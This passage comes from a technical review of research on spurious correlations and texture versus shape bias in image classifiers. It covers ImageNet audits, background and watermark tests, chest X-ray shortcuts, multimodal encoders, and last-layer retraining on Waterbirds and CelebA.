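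### Robustness without a preference for shape

Geirhos and colleagues also reported practical benefits from stylised training. A ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary images had a mean error score of 69.3 on photographs with corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects, compared with 76.7 for one trained only on ordinary images. It was also better at locating objects in a detection task. They attributed these gains to the network's greater reliance on shape, which noise disturbs less than texture.

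Their own results give a reason for doubt, because the network trained only on stylised images was slightly worse than the ordinary one on the same corruptions (77.3) and no better at detection. This comparison is not decisive. The stylised-image network was much less accurate on clean photographs (60.2% compared with 76.1%), and it did better than the ordinary one on most of a different set of distortions.

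Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations. They trained small ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes, using different versions of the photographs alongside the originals. One version was an edge map, which keeps the contours and removes the texture. Another blended each photograph equally with a stylised edge map. All the networks reached about 87% on clean photographs, which makes it fairer to compare their robustness. The table gives the counts of their answers on 100 cue-conflict images and the shape bias calculated from them.

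| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

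The edge-map network chose the shape class four times as often as the ordinary network, but it was slightly less robust. The most robust network chose the shape class for only 22 images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works by adding variety while keeping the images fairly close to natural photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

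They judge shape bias mainly by the number of shape answers, so they describe the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order. Their main conclusion holds under either measure, because the edge-map network has a much higher shape bias than the ordinary one but is no more robust. They found the same pattern with 200 classes and with several other architectures.

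The experiment doesn't rule out that some ways of using shape help. A network that learned from clean, thin contours might fail on noisy images because noise adds false edges, but one that used the overall arrangement of parts might not have this problem.

Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that ordinary training produces useful shape features but gives them little weight. They kept the ordinary network's convolutional filters fixed and used stylised images to adjust only the scale and offset of each channel in the normalisation layers. On a larger set of 400 conflict images, the number of shape answers rose from 63 to 130. Separate adjustments for corrupted images raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. This shows that the existing filters could support much better performance, but it is not a fair test of robustness to new corruptions because the network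 had seen blurred images during the adjustment. Linear probes had similarly recovered more shape information from ResNet-50 than its output used.

### Whether shape bias predicts generalisation

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained and used no data beyond ImageNet. Shape bias did not predict performance across the full range of tests. On ordinary ImageNet photographs and similar test sets, networks with more shape bias were consistently less accurate.

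Hermann and colleagues found instead that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy across 16 high-performing networks with different architectures. The two results are compatible because a better architecture may extract both shape and texture more effectively, while training a fixed architecture to suppress texture removes information that helps on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper argue that earlier studies may have mistaken effects of architecture for effects of shape bias.

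Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias was moderately linked to accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and stylised photographs. This makes sense, because such images lack the usual textures. Part of the link may arise because the stylised photographs resemble the images used to measure shape bias. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy on these images and against adversarial attacks was highest at a shape bias near 0.5 and lower on either side.

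More data did not necessarily change the preference either. A ResNet-50 trained without labels on 100 million additional photographs generally performed better than the baseline but had the same shape bias, 0.21.

Kihara and colleagues used guidance from an event-camera network to raise a ResNet-34's shape bias from 0.21 to 0.38, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. To test how well the features transferred to other tasks, they froze them and trained linear classifiers on 19 other datasets. The guided network averaged 1.6 points higher than the ordinary one. A network trained partly on stylised images also did better than the ordinary one on cue-conflict images, but it averaged 0.9 points lower across the 19 datasets and did worse on 12 of them.

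A third network, guided by one trained on edge maps, gained 4.2 points on sketches, compared with 4.4 for the event-guided network. Its shape bias was only 0.27, and its average gain on the 19 datasets was 0.2 points. In these networks, neither shape bias nor accuracy on sketches reliably predicted how useful the features would be elsewhere.

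## Spurious correlations found in real image datasets

BagNets often identify the tench by fingers in front of a greenish background. Brendel and Bethge found that the tench photographs typically show someone holding the fish up like a trophy.

Hands correlate with the tench class because anglers like to pose with a catch and few people photograph the fish under water. A dataset made from existing photographs will therefore contain many hands in this class, even if every label is correct.

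Test accuracy can hide a network's reliance on a spurious correlation, as it can for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Suppose that 80% of tench photographs, in both the training and test sets, show a hand, and that hands appear in no other class. A network that had learned only to detect hands would classify 80% of the test tench correctly. It would misclassify every tench photographed without a hand, but the 80% score alone would not show that the errors followed this pattern.

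Brendel and Bethge also found that BagNets largely ignored some backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer, so a network does not necessarily use every correlation in its training data. In ordinary networks, the evidence for a class is harder to trace to one part of the image, so researchers have looked for spurious features in the late layers.

### Auditing single units before the output

Each of ResNet-50's class scores is a weighted sum of the activations in the penultimate layer (the layer just before the output), so each unit there adds exactly its activation multiplied by its weight. A unit that adds a lot is therefore used in the classification, but we still need to find out what it responds to.

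Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, audited 232 ImageNet classes for spurious correlations. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because its units are easier to interpret than a standard network's, and calculated how much each of its 2,048 penultimate-layer units adds to each class score on average. They kept the five largest contributors per class, which gave 1,160 combinations of class and unit. For each combination, five crowd workers saw the images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it more strongly. The workers judged whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

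Most workers chose a separate object or the background for 160 of the 1,160 combinations. These spurious features affected 93 of the 232 classes (40%). Fingers were again a spurious feature, this time for "Band Aid". For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious.

Singla and Feizi selected classes on which networks did especially well or especially badly, so their 40% figure doesn't describe ImageNet as a whole. It may also be too low for the classes they studied, because spurious features were more common among the fourth and fifth largest contributors than among the top ones. An audit of more units would probably have found more of them.

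They then tested whether ordinary networks depend on the same features. For each feature, they took the class's 65 training images that most activated the unit and added noise to the region where the unit responded. For "drake", a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the unaltered images. Noise in a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a part of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one genuine feature.

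These figures describe extreme cases. The 65 images are about 5% of a class and were chosen because the feature is prominent in them, so the drake result applies to photographs with especially conspicuous water. The count of 34 classes also uses a loose criterion, since a class needs only one unfavourable pairing of features to be included.

Averaged over classes, adding noise to spurious regions hurt the performance of four ordinary networks about as much as adding it to genuine regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not differentiate between the object and its surroundings. But noise adds a new pattern to the image as well as obscuring an old one, and a network might do worse with a noisy patch anywhere. The experiment shows that the surroundings affect the prediction, but it can't show whether the water alone would be enough for a network to predict "drake".

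### Splitting a class score into components

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for features that are sufficient on their own for a classifier to predict a class. They also used directions in the penultimate layer instead of single units, because a polysemantic unit can contribute to several classes.

For an image $x$ and a class $k$, let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of what each unit adds to the class score, and $\bar{\psi}_k$ the average of these lists over the training images of the class. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ along which the lists vary most. The contribution of direction $l$ to the score is

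$$\alpha_l(x) = \left(\sum_j v_{lj}\right)\left(v_l \cdot \left(\psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k\right)\right)$$

and the class score is a constant plus the sum of all these contributions. Suppose there are two units, which add 3 and 1 on average and 5 and 2 for one particular image. The image is above average by (2, 1), so its score is 3 points higher than usual. With the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the first contributes 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 and the second 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08, which again adds up to 3. Nothing is lost in the conversion, but a direction can correspond to a subgroup of the photographs more closely than a single unit does.

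The search for spurious features then has four steps:

1. Compute the directions for one class from its training images, and keep the 128 with the most variance.
2. For each direction, start from a plain grey image and adjust the pixels, within a fixed limit, to raise the direction's contribution to the score.
3. Keep the ten directions whose pictures the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence.
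4. Show a person these pictures, together with the five training images in which each direction contributes most and heatmaps of where it responds.

The person marks a direction as spurious if the picture mainly shows something other than the class object, that thing appears consistently in the training images, and the heatmaps mostly highlight areas outside the object. For one direction of "hummingbird", the picture showed a bird feeder and no bird. If the classifier confidently labels such a picture "hummingbird", that strongly suggests the feeder alone is enough to produce the label.

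Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. A second person checked the 337 directions marked as spurious, and 322 remained, in 233 classes. These counts are lower bounds, because the labelling covered only ten directions per class and used strict criteria.

The hummingbird result also shows that a spurious feature need not be common in its class. A full feeder is visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one is visible in another 15%. But feeders appear in no other class, so every training image with a feeder is labeled hummingbird. A network can learn to use the feeder in those images and the bird in the rest.

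### Photographs with the feature but without the object

The pictures Neuhaus and colleagues had generated from a grey image were unnatural and made with an adversarially trained network, so the team looked for real photographs that contain the spurious feature but not the object. They sorted the 9 million photographs in Open Images by how much the direction contributed to the score, then checked the top results by eye. They found photographs of feeders, graffiti and plants that the original network and three ordinary networks all classified as "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala", respectively.

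From such photographs they built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each of 100 features. Networks are scored by the area under the curve (AUC). For hummingbirds, this is the chance that the network gives "hummingbird" a higher probability for a randomly chosen photograph of a hummingbird than for one of a feeder without a hummingbird. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the average over the 100 classes for some of the networks.

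| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
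| CLIP ViT-L (transformer) | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |

Training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes, raised the AUC of the same architecture from 0.803 to 0.910 in one case and from 0.850 to 0.917 in another. One reason may be that ImageNet-21k has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network has to learn to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. Some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop", were still strongly affected. Higher accuracy does not guarantee a higher AUC, as a comparison of ResNet-101 and ResNet-50 shows.

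The adversarially trained network had the worst score, although such networks classify by shape rather than texture more often than ordinary ones do. Its score is partly due to the study design, because Neuhaus and colleagues used this network to find the features and select the images. However, a second adversarially trained ResNet-50, which was not used in the selection, scored only 0.651. Both networks are also much less accurate than the others, which may account for some of the gap.

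The test is better for comparing networks than for estimating how often they mistake feeders for hummingbirds in everyday use. The AUC doesn't measure that rate because the set contains only difficult cases, photographs that at least two of four networks had already misclassified.

These networks also cannot answer "none of the above". A photograph of a feeder without a bird has no correct label among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so "hummingbird" may be the most sensible label available. Errors on images that do have a correct label are stronger evidence of a spurious correlation. Networks labelled photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class and no hummingbird was present. They also labelled many photographs of fountains with a water jet as "fireboat", because jets are more common in the training images of fireboats. Errors like those on fountains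 can lower ordinary test accuracy, but errors on empty feeders cannot, because the test set contains no such images.

The two audits overlap only partly. Singla and Feizi's method reported no spurious feature for 46 of Spurious ImageNet's 100 classes, including the tench. By Neuhaus and colleagues' count, it found more features overall (630 in 357 classes), since it accepts features that are not sufficient on their own. The audits used different networks and looked at different numbers of candidates, so neither list should be treated as complete.

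The directions' contributions add up to the class score, so Neuhaus and colleagues could remove a spurious direction without retraining. They subtracted its contribution whenever it was positive. This raised the adversarially trained network's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. They found matching directions in other networks by looking for activations that varied with the original directions across the training images. AUC rose less in these networks, for example from 0.850 to 0.859 in ViT-B, and accuracy barely changed.

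### Swapped backgrounds and added watermarks

Audits of late layers depend on a person's judgement of what a feature shows. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a suspected cue in advance and changing it in the image. *Noise or Signal* (2020) did this for backgrounds, using a reduced version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Networks could classify accurately from backgrounds alone. This shows that the backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that networks rely on it when the object is present.

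To measure reliance, the study pasted objects onto new backgrounds. In one version the background came from another photograph of the same class, and in the other from a randomly chosen class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{background gap} = A_{\text{same class}} - A_{\text{random class}}$$

If a network classifies 90% of the first kind correctly and 80% of the second, its gap is 10 points. Comparing the random backgrounds with the original photographs would exaggerate the gap, because cutting and pasting leaves artefacts that could cause errors. Both kinds of image contain these artefacts, so their effect largely cancels out. The study found that networks misclassify images because of the background, particularly when it comes from a different class.

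A random background removes a helpful scene and may also supply evidence for the wrong class. A neutral background removes the scene without adding a misleading one. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which reports that recognition declines steadily as semantic distance increases, used this kind of control, with objects on plain black, plain white or a noise pattern. Even a plain background is not perfectly neutral, because training images seldom show objects on solid black.

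Watermarks are a useful contrast to backgrounds because they are unrelated to the scene. *MiMu* (2025) tested both cues on the nine-class images, using random backgrounds, random watermarks or both together. The networks relied only weakly on watermarks and more heavily on backgrounds. When both cues were present, performance often fell between the results for each cue alone. This difference in reliance probably depends on how large and visible the watermarks are and how closely they correlate with the label in training, so it may not hold for watermarks that occur naturally in a dataset.

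### Removing one patch at a time

Some ImageNet images contain watermarks, and some transformers are sensitive to them. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) found validation images in which the patches under a watermark affected the model's prediction more than the patches showing the object.

Their method uses a convenient property of transformers. A convolutional network needs a complete image, so hiding part of it means painting something else over it, such as a grey square. A transformer takes a list of patches, and it still works if one is missing. Kang and colleagues removed each of an image's 196 patches in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. They then compared the most important patch outside the object's bounding box with the most important one inside it:

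$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest fall from a patch outside the box}}{\text{largest fall from a patch inside the box}}$$

M-TSI stands for maximum token spuriosity index. If removing a patch of watermark lowers the probability by 0.2, and the largest drop from removing a patch of the object is 0.1, the index is 2. A second index uses average drops instead of the largest ones.

The comparison used three networks with the same architecture and about 26,000 validation images that all three classified correctly. The index averaged 0.64 for a network trained with labels, 0.68 for a masked autoencoder and 0.35 for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. In a typical image, then, the most influential patch lies on or near the object. Because the architecture was the same, the difference between the networks shows that training affects how strongly a network uses the surroundings.

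Neuhaus and colleagues attribute spurious features mainly to the training set, because the features they found in one network also affected others. This is compatible with an effect of the training method, since the photographs determine which correlations are available and the training method can make a network more or less dependent on them. In Kang and colleagues' data, the same three classes had the highest index in all three networks: "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". The index for "space bar" ranged from 2.56 to 4.99 across the networks.

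"Space bar" was also one of the classes for which Singla and Feizi found only spurious features. But this may reflect the definition of "spurious" more than the networks' behaviour. The bounding box contains only the one long key, so the rest of the keyboard counts as surroundings. A person who saw the key in isolation might not recognise it either. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can also result from inconsistent boxes, as in the rapeseed class, where one box covers a few plants and another covers a whole field.

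Removing one patch at a time can also miss a spurious feature. If an angler's hands cover ten patches, removing one may hardly change the probability because the other nine remain. The index therefore works best for compact cues such as a line of text, and it could understate a network's dependence on water or grass.

### The graffiti on freight cars

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined seven cases, each from an ImageNet class with a known spurious feature. In one, graffiti contributed to a transformer's freight-car feature. For each class, the researchers identified the spurious feature inside the network from a single image.

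They then removed these features. ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%, and the mean AUC on photographs with only the spurious feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, which uses all the training images of a class, raised it to 0.917, so using one feature from one image per class gave about four-fifths of that improvement. This result is better evidence than a label or a heatmap because it shows that the feature changes the network's output in the expected direction.

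The small fall in overall accuracy could hide a much larger fall in the seven edited classes, which have only about 350 of the 50,000 validation images. A fall of 0.1 points is about 50 images, and if all of these were in the edited classes, the model would now misclassify one in seven of their images that it used to get right. Accuracy on real freight cars, with and without graffiti, would be a better check.

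Removing one cue can also increase a network's dependence on others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect, which a 2023 study documented, and notes that any set of corrections covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. A network that no longer uses graffiti might rely more on railway tracks, for example, but the freight-car experiment did not test for this.

### Hospitals in chest X-rays

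Such correlations have practical consequences in medicine. In 2018, Zech and colleagues examined a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but worked less well at other hospitals. According to a summary by Neuhaus and colleagues, this happened because the network had learned to identify the hospital the training data came from.

A made-up example shows how this can produce a good test result. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 300 images from the first, which treats many seriously ill patients, and in 10 from the second. A network that recognised only the hospital would give every image from the first a high score and every image from the second a low one. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, drawn at random from the whole dataset, it would rank them correctly 78% of the time (counting ties as half), without any information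 about their lungs. If it gave every image from a third hospital the same score, the figure there would be 50%.

The network would pass an ordinary test, because the test images would come from the same two hospitals. Testing it at a hospital that contributed no training data would expose the problem. Scoring it separately for each of the original hospitals would too, since it couldn't distinguish patients within either one.

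X-rays contain several cues to their origin. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) reports that the corners of chest X-rays contain a large amount of text, markers and medical equipment, which can serve as shortcuts if they are correlated with the diagnosis. Equipment may be especially difficult to deal with because a tube or monitor lead can show that a patient is already in intensive care, which is related to the illness but isn't a sign of pneumonia in the lungs. A network that depended on such equipment might do worst on the patients a screening tool is supposed to find, those whose illness no one has noticed yet.

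Kang and colleagues looked for a similar problem in mammograms. They trained three transformers to classify breast masses, reached accuracy close to the best published for the dataset, and measured how much each patch influenced the result. The influential patches were in the breast in some images and outside it in others, for instance in fat tissue of the chest. They give only a few examples, so it isn't clear how common this is or whether it would lower accuracy at another hospital. The examples do show that a model can reach near-record accuracy on a medical dataset while relying on the wrong region in some images.

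### Image encoders in multimodal models

Multimodal language models answer questions about images, usually with the help of a vision transformer that converts the image into a form the language model can use. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models depend on spurious cues. For each object, GPT-4 suggested things that often appear alongside it, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly they contained each suggestion. The researchers then asked the model whether the object was present and compared its answers for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs.

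On 100 ImageNet classes, the 2026 model Qwen3.5 recognised the object in 97.0% of photographs with the strongest spurious cue and 83.3% of those without it. On everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, GPT-4o-mini's figures were 88.0% and 67.6%. GPT-4o-mini also gave more false positives when the cue was present, reporting an absent object in 5.2% of ImageNet photographs with the cue and 0.2% of those without it. For LLaVA, another of the five models, the strongest cue for a bird was a feeder, much as it was for hummingbirds in ImageNet classifiers.

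The averages are probably somewhat too high. For each class, the researchers reported the suggestion with the largest gap out of up to 32, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value. They did compare the gaps with a random baseline and found a real difference. Photographs without the cue may also be harder to classify for other reasons. For example, a fire hydrant in a warehouse might be badly lit or seen from an odd angle.

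These tests can't show whether the dependence lies in the image encoder or in the language model, which may have learned from text that hydrants stand in streets. To test the encoder alone, Hosseini and colleagues averaged its activations over all patches and trained a linear probe on them to recognise each object. The probes were about 6 points less accurate on photographs without the spurious cue, close to the 5.9-point gap for the full Qwen2-VL model on the same dataset. The probes' gap varied but persisted when the researchers changed the size and composition of the training set.

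This is good evidence that the encoder's output contains the spurious cue in an easily readable form, but weaker evidence that the encoder causes the language model's errors. If most hydrant photographs in the probe's training set show streets, the probe may learn to use the street even if the language model does not. Language-based remedies had little effect on the full models. For example, listing the likely spurious cues in the prompt did not remove the gap. This is consistent with the problem beginning before the language model.

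### When context is useful

People use context too. Water makes it more likely that a brown shape is a duck, so relying on it is not necessarily a fault. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful only if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. By that standard, it is not harmful for a network to raise its score for "drake" when an image contains water, as long as it doesn't predict "drake" from water without a bird.

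The standard is practical because researchers can test it with photographs, but it doesn't cover every harmful case. A network might predict "tench" only when an image contains both a fish and a hand. The hand alone would not trigger the class, so it would count as harmless, yet the network would miss every tench photographed without a hand. Finding this failure requires photographs of the object without the feature, which swapped backgrounds and the SpurLens rankings provide.

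Whether a correlation is useful also depends on where people will use the network. Hands are a good clue to a tench for sorting anglers' holiday photographs but useless for counting fish with an underwater camera, even though the training images are the same in both cases. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a general result that no method can determine from the training data alone which features will remain reliable. Someone has to supply further information, for example by labelling the feature, collecting data from another source or stating which changes to an image should not matter.

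Neuhaus and colleagues noticed that the standard crop of a test image often cuts out the object in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", leaving only the surroundings. After they removed the spurious directions, the network misclassified some of these images, which it had previously classified correctly from the surroundings. They regard that loss of accuracy as a good sign. Guessing "puck" from an ice rink is reasonable if the task is to predict the label, but not if the task is to find the puck.

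The same distinction applies to the X-rays. If pneumonia really is thirty times as common at one hospital as at another, the hospital is relevant to a patient's risk. But the doctor already knows which hospital the patient is in, and wants to know what the X-ray adds. A score that combines the X-ray evidence with the hospital's pneumonia rate would lead the doctor to count the hospital's effect on risk twice.

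## Where planted correlations sit in the network and whether retraining removes them

Nobody set how often feeders appear beside hummingbirds in ImageNet, and no copy of the dataset exists that differs only in its feeders. Researchers therefore plant correlations to measure their effects inside a network. They choose which part of the image defines the class, which part merely predicts it, and how often the two agree. They can then train the same network at several strengths of correlation, or swap one part of a test image and follow the effect through the layers. However, planted cues are often simpler and cleaner than natural ones, such as the water behind a duck.

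### Birds on the wrong background

The most widely used dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which combines birds from one photo collection with backgrounds from another. The network classifies each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird, with land behind landbirds and water behind waterbirds. The two matching groups have 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two mismatched groups have 184 and 56.

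A network that looked only at the background would classify 95% of such images correctly and get every mismatched one wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the minimum over the groups:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} A_g$$

Here $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$. If a network scores 99%, 98%, 80% and 75% on the four groups, its worst-group accuracy is 75%. The background-only network's worst-group accuracy would be zero. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) notes that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, so even a network that used only the bird would probably score below 100%.

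### What late layers keep when two features predict the label

When background and bird both predict the label, a network might learn only one of them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this with artificial images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from random weights and used linear probes to read each feature from the late layers. In AlexNet they probed the last pooling layer and the two fully connected layers before the output, and in ResNet-50 they probed the activations just before and after average pooling. Even in untrained networks, the probes beat chance on all three features. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

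In one experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly. When these were shape and colour, a probe could decode colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet but did considerably worse on shape. At two of the three layers, it did worse on shape than it had before training, so the network had partly suppressed shape. When the features were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode, and the network partly suppressed texture. In both cases, the network favoured the feature that was easier to decode before training.

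Here classification relied more on shape than on texture, the reverse of the usual result for ImageNet networks. A square of 10 by 10 pixels was enough to tell the textures apart, so they were not too coarse for small filters. Which feature is easier to learn evidently depends on the images as well as the architecture.

Hermann and Lampinen then made one feature a perfect predictor and the other a partial one. The perfect predictor always became easier to read during training, while the partial one generally stayed the same or became harder to read. The strength of the partial predictor's correlation made little difference until the two features matched 90% of the time, when it became slightly easier to read. Waterbirds resembles this case, because the bird always determines the label and the background agrees with it 95% of the time. Both bird and background are therefore likely to be found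 in the late layers.

A further experiment shows when this expectation could fail. The inputs were lists of 32 ones and zeros containing two features. A single linear layer could compute the easy feature, while the hard one required several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer network relied more on the easy one even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. A probe could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it. The exact percentages may differ for image classifiers, since these inputs were not images and there were only 256 training examples. But the experiment shows that a network can fail to encode a useful feature when a less reliable one is much easier to learn.

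### Refitting only the output layer

If the late layers hold both features, the fault may lie in how the output layer weights them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested a repair that changes only those weights:

1. Train the network in the usual way on the full, unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze all the others.
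3. Make a small balanced set by keeping every image from the smallest group and sampling the same number from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new output layer to the frozen features of these images, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

They repeated the last two steps ten times with different samples and averaged the weights. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the correlated feature is gender, because blond men make up only 1% of the images. The mean is weighted by each group's share of the training set.

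| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Mean accuracy falls by about four points on both datasets, presumably because the new output layer no longer uses a cue that is usually right. For comparison, a method that trains the whole network to improve accuracy on its worst group reached 91.4% on that group for Waterbirds and 88.9% for CelebA, but it needs a group label for every training image.

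Suppose, as an invented example, that the late layer has an object feature, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a background feature, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. The network outputs "waterbird" if the weighted sum of the two is positive. Before the repair the weights are (1, 2), so a waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified. The repair changes the weights to (1, 0), so the same bird gets +1 and is classified correctly. A waterbird on water drops from 3 to 1 and is still classified correctly. The background feature is still −1 for land, and a probe with weights of (0, 1) would read it perfectly, so the repair changes which features the network uses but not which ones it encodes.

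Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed that networks misled by the background had still encoded the bird. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared against its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the ordinary test set but 94% when the same birds appeared against plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds did only slightly better on the grey images, at 94.7%.

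All of these networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet has many bird classes. The result may therefore show only that training on Waterbirds did not destroy existing bird features. A second test avoids this problem by using networks trained from random weights on Dominoes, images that stack one small picture on top of another. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, the planted cue, and the bottom half was the object to classify. When the digit matched the object's class in 95% or 99% of training images, a probe fitted to balanced data classified the object almost as well as a network trained on the objects alone.

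When the planted feature and the class agreed in every image, the network's own worst-group accuracy was 0%. A probe could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy, but it could not do the same for cars and trucks, which are harder to distinguish. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that the difficulty of the neglected feature matters.

Refitting the output layer has less effect on texture preference than on planted correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the output layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on stylised ImageNet, which raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Geirhos and colleagues reached a shape bias of 81% by training the whole network on such images. The output layer therefore explains part of the preference for texture, but most of the difference between the ordinary network and the one trained on stylised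 images seems to come from the features below that layer.

### Whether retraining needs balanced data

Balancing the groups requires knowing about the correlation and labeling enough images. This is easy when the correlation is planted and much harder when no one has noticed it, as could happen with fish that are often photographed in anglers' hands. Earlier work had suggested that balanced data might not always be necessary, because retraining sometimes helped even when the new output layer was fitted to data as unbalanced as the training set.

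Hill and colleagues tested that claim by varying the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set used for refitting. They also trained the ordinary networks on the held-out images, so that retraining would not benefit from extra data. Retraining the output layer clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. This explains the earlier success on Waterbirds, where the researchers had refitted the output layer on half of the validation set, which has more even groups than the training set.

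Some methods balance the groups without labels by using the first network's mistakes. One that Hill and colleagues examined, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out image the weight

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the first network gave to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for the size of the class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours difficult images. With $\gamma = 4$, an image whose correct class got a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one of the same class that got 0.9. If the network relies on the background, the difficult images will mostly be mismatched birds, so the weighting brings the groups closer to balance.

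Several related methods assume that a network learns the planted feature first, so its early errors reveal the minority images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports this assumption when planted features are frequent and strong, because the part of the output they drive converges much faster than the part driven by the object. But in *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) constructed an artificial task in which a network learns both features at the same time, and methods that rely on the order of learning can fail completely on it.

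Group labels still clearly improve accuracy on the mismatched images in Waterbirds. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) from random weights. Accuracy on these images was 67.4% with ordinary training, 67.7% to 69.2% with three methods that infer the groups from the training loss, and 75.0% to 76.7% with three that use group labels. Last-layer retraining, which needs only a small balanced set, reached 73.3%.

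### When the object feature is weak or mixed with the background

The gain from 67.4% to 73.3% is much smaller than the gain Kirichenko and colleagues reported on the same dataset. The figures are not directly comparable, because Chew and Wang used a smaller network and measured accuracy on all mismatched images together, which can hide the worst group. The starting weights are probably the main reason for the difference. Training a network from scratch to tell birds apart is hard with only 4,795 images, and even the methods that used full group labels stayed below 77%. Refitting the output layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers never learned well.

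In Qiu and colleagues' artificial tasks, simple planted features and strong correlations slowed the learning of the core feature, which defines the label. Given unlimited data, the network still learned the core feature perfectly, even when the planted feature agreed with it 99% of the time. With limited data, slower learning led to worse performance.

Chew and Wang propose a different limit, which is that average pooling mixes the two features before they reach the output layer. They tested this on Dominoes images with a digit in one half and a small photograph to classify in the other. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another image and measured how much the network's output changed. The object's share of the total effect is

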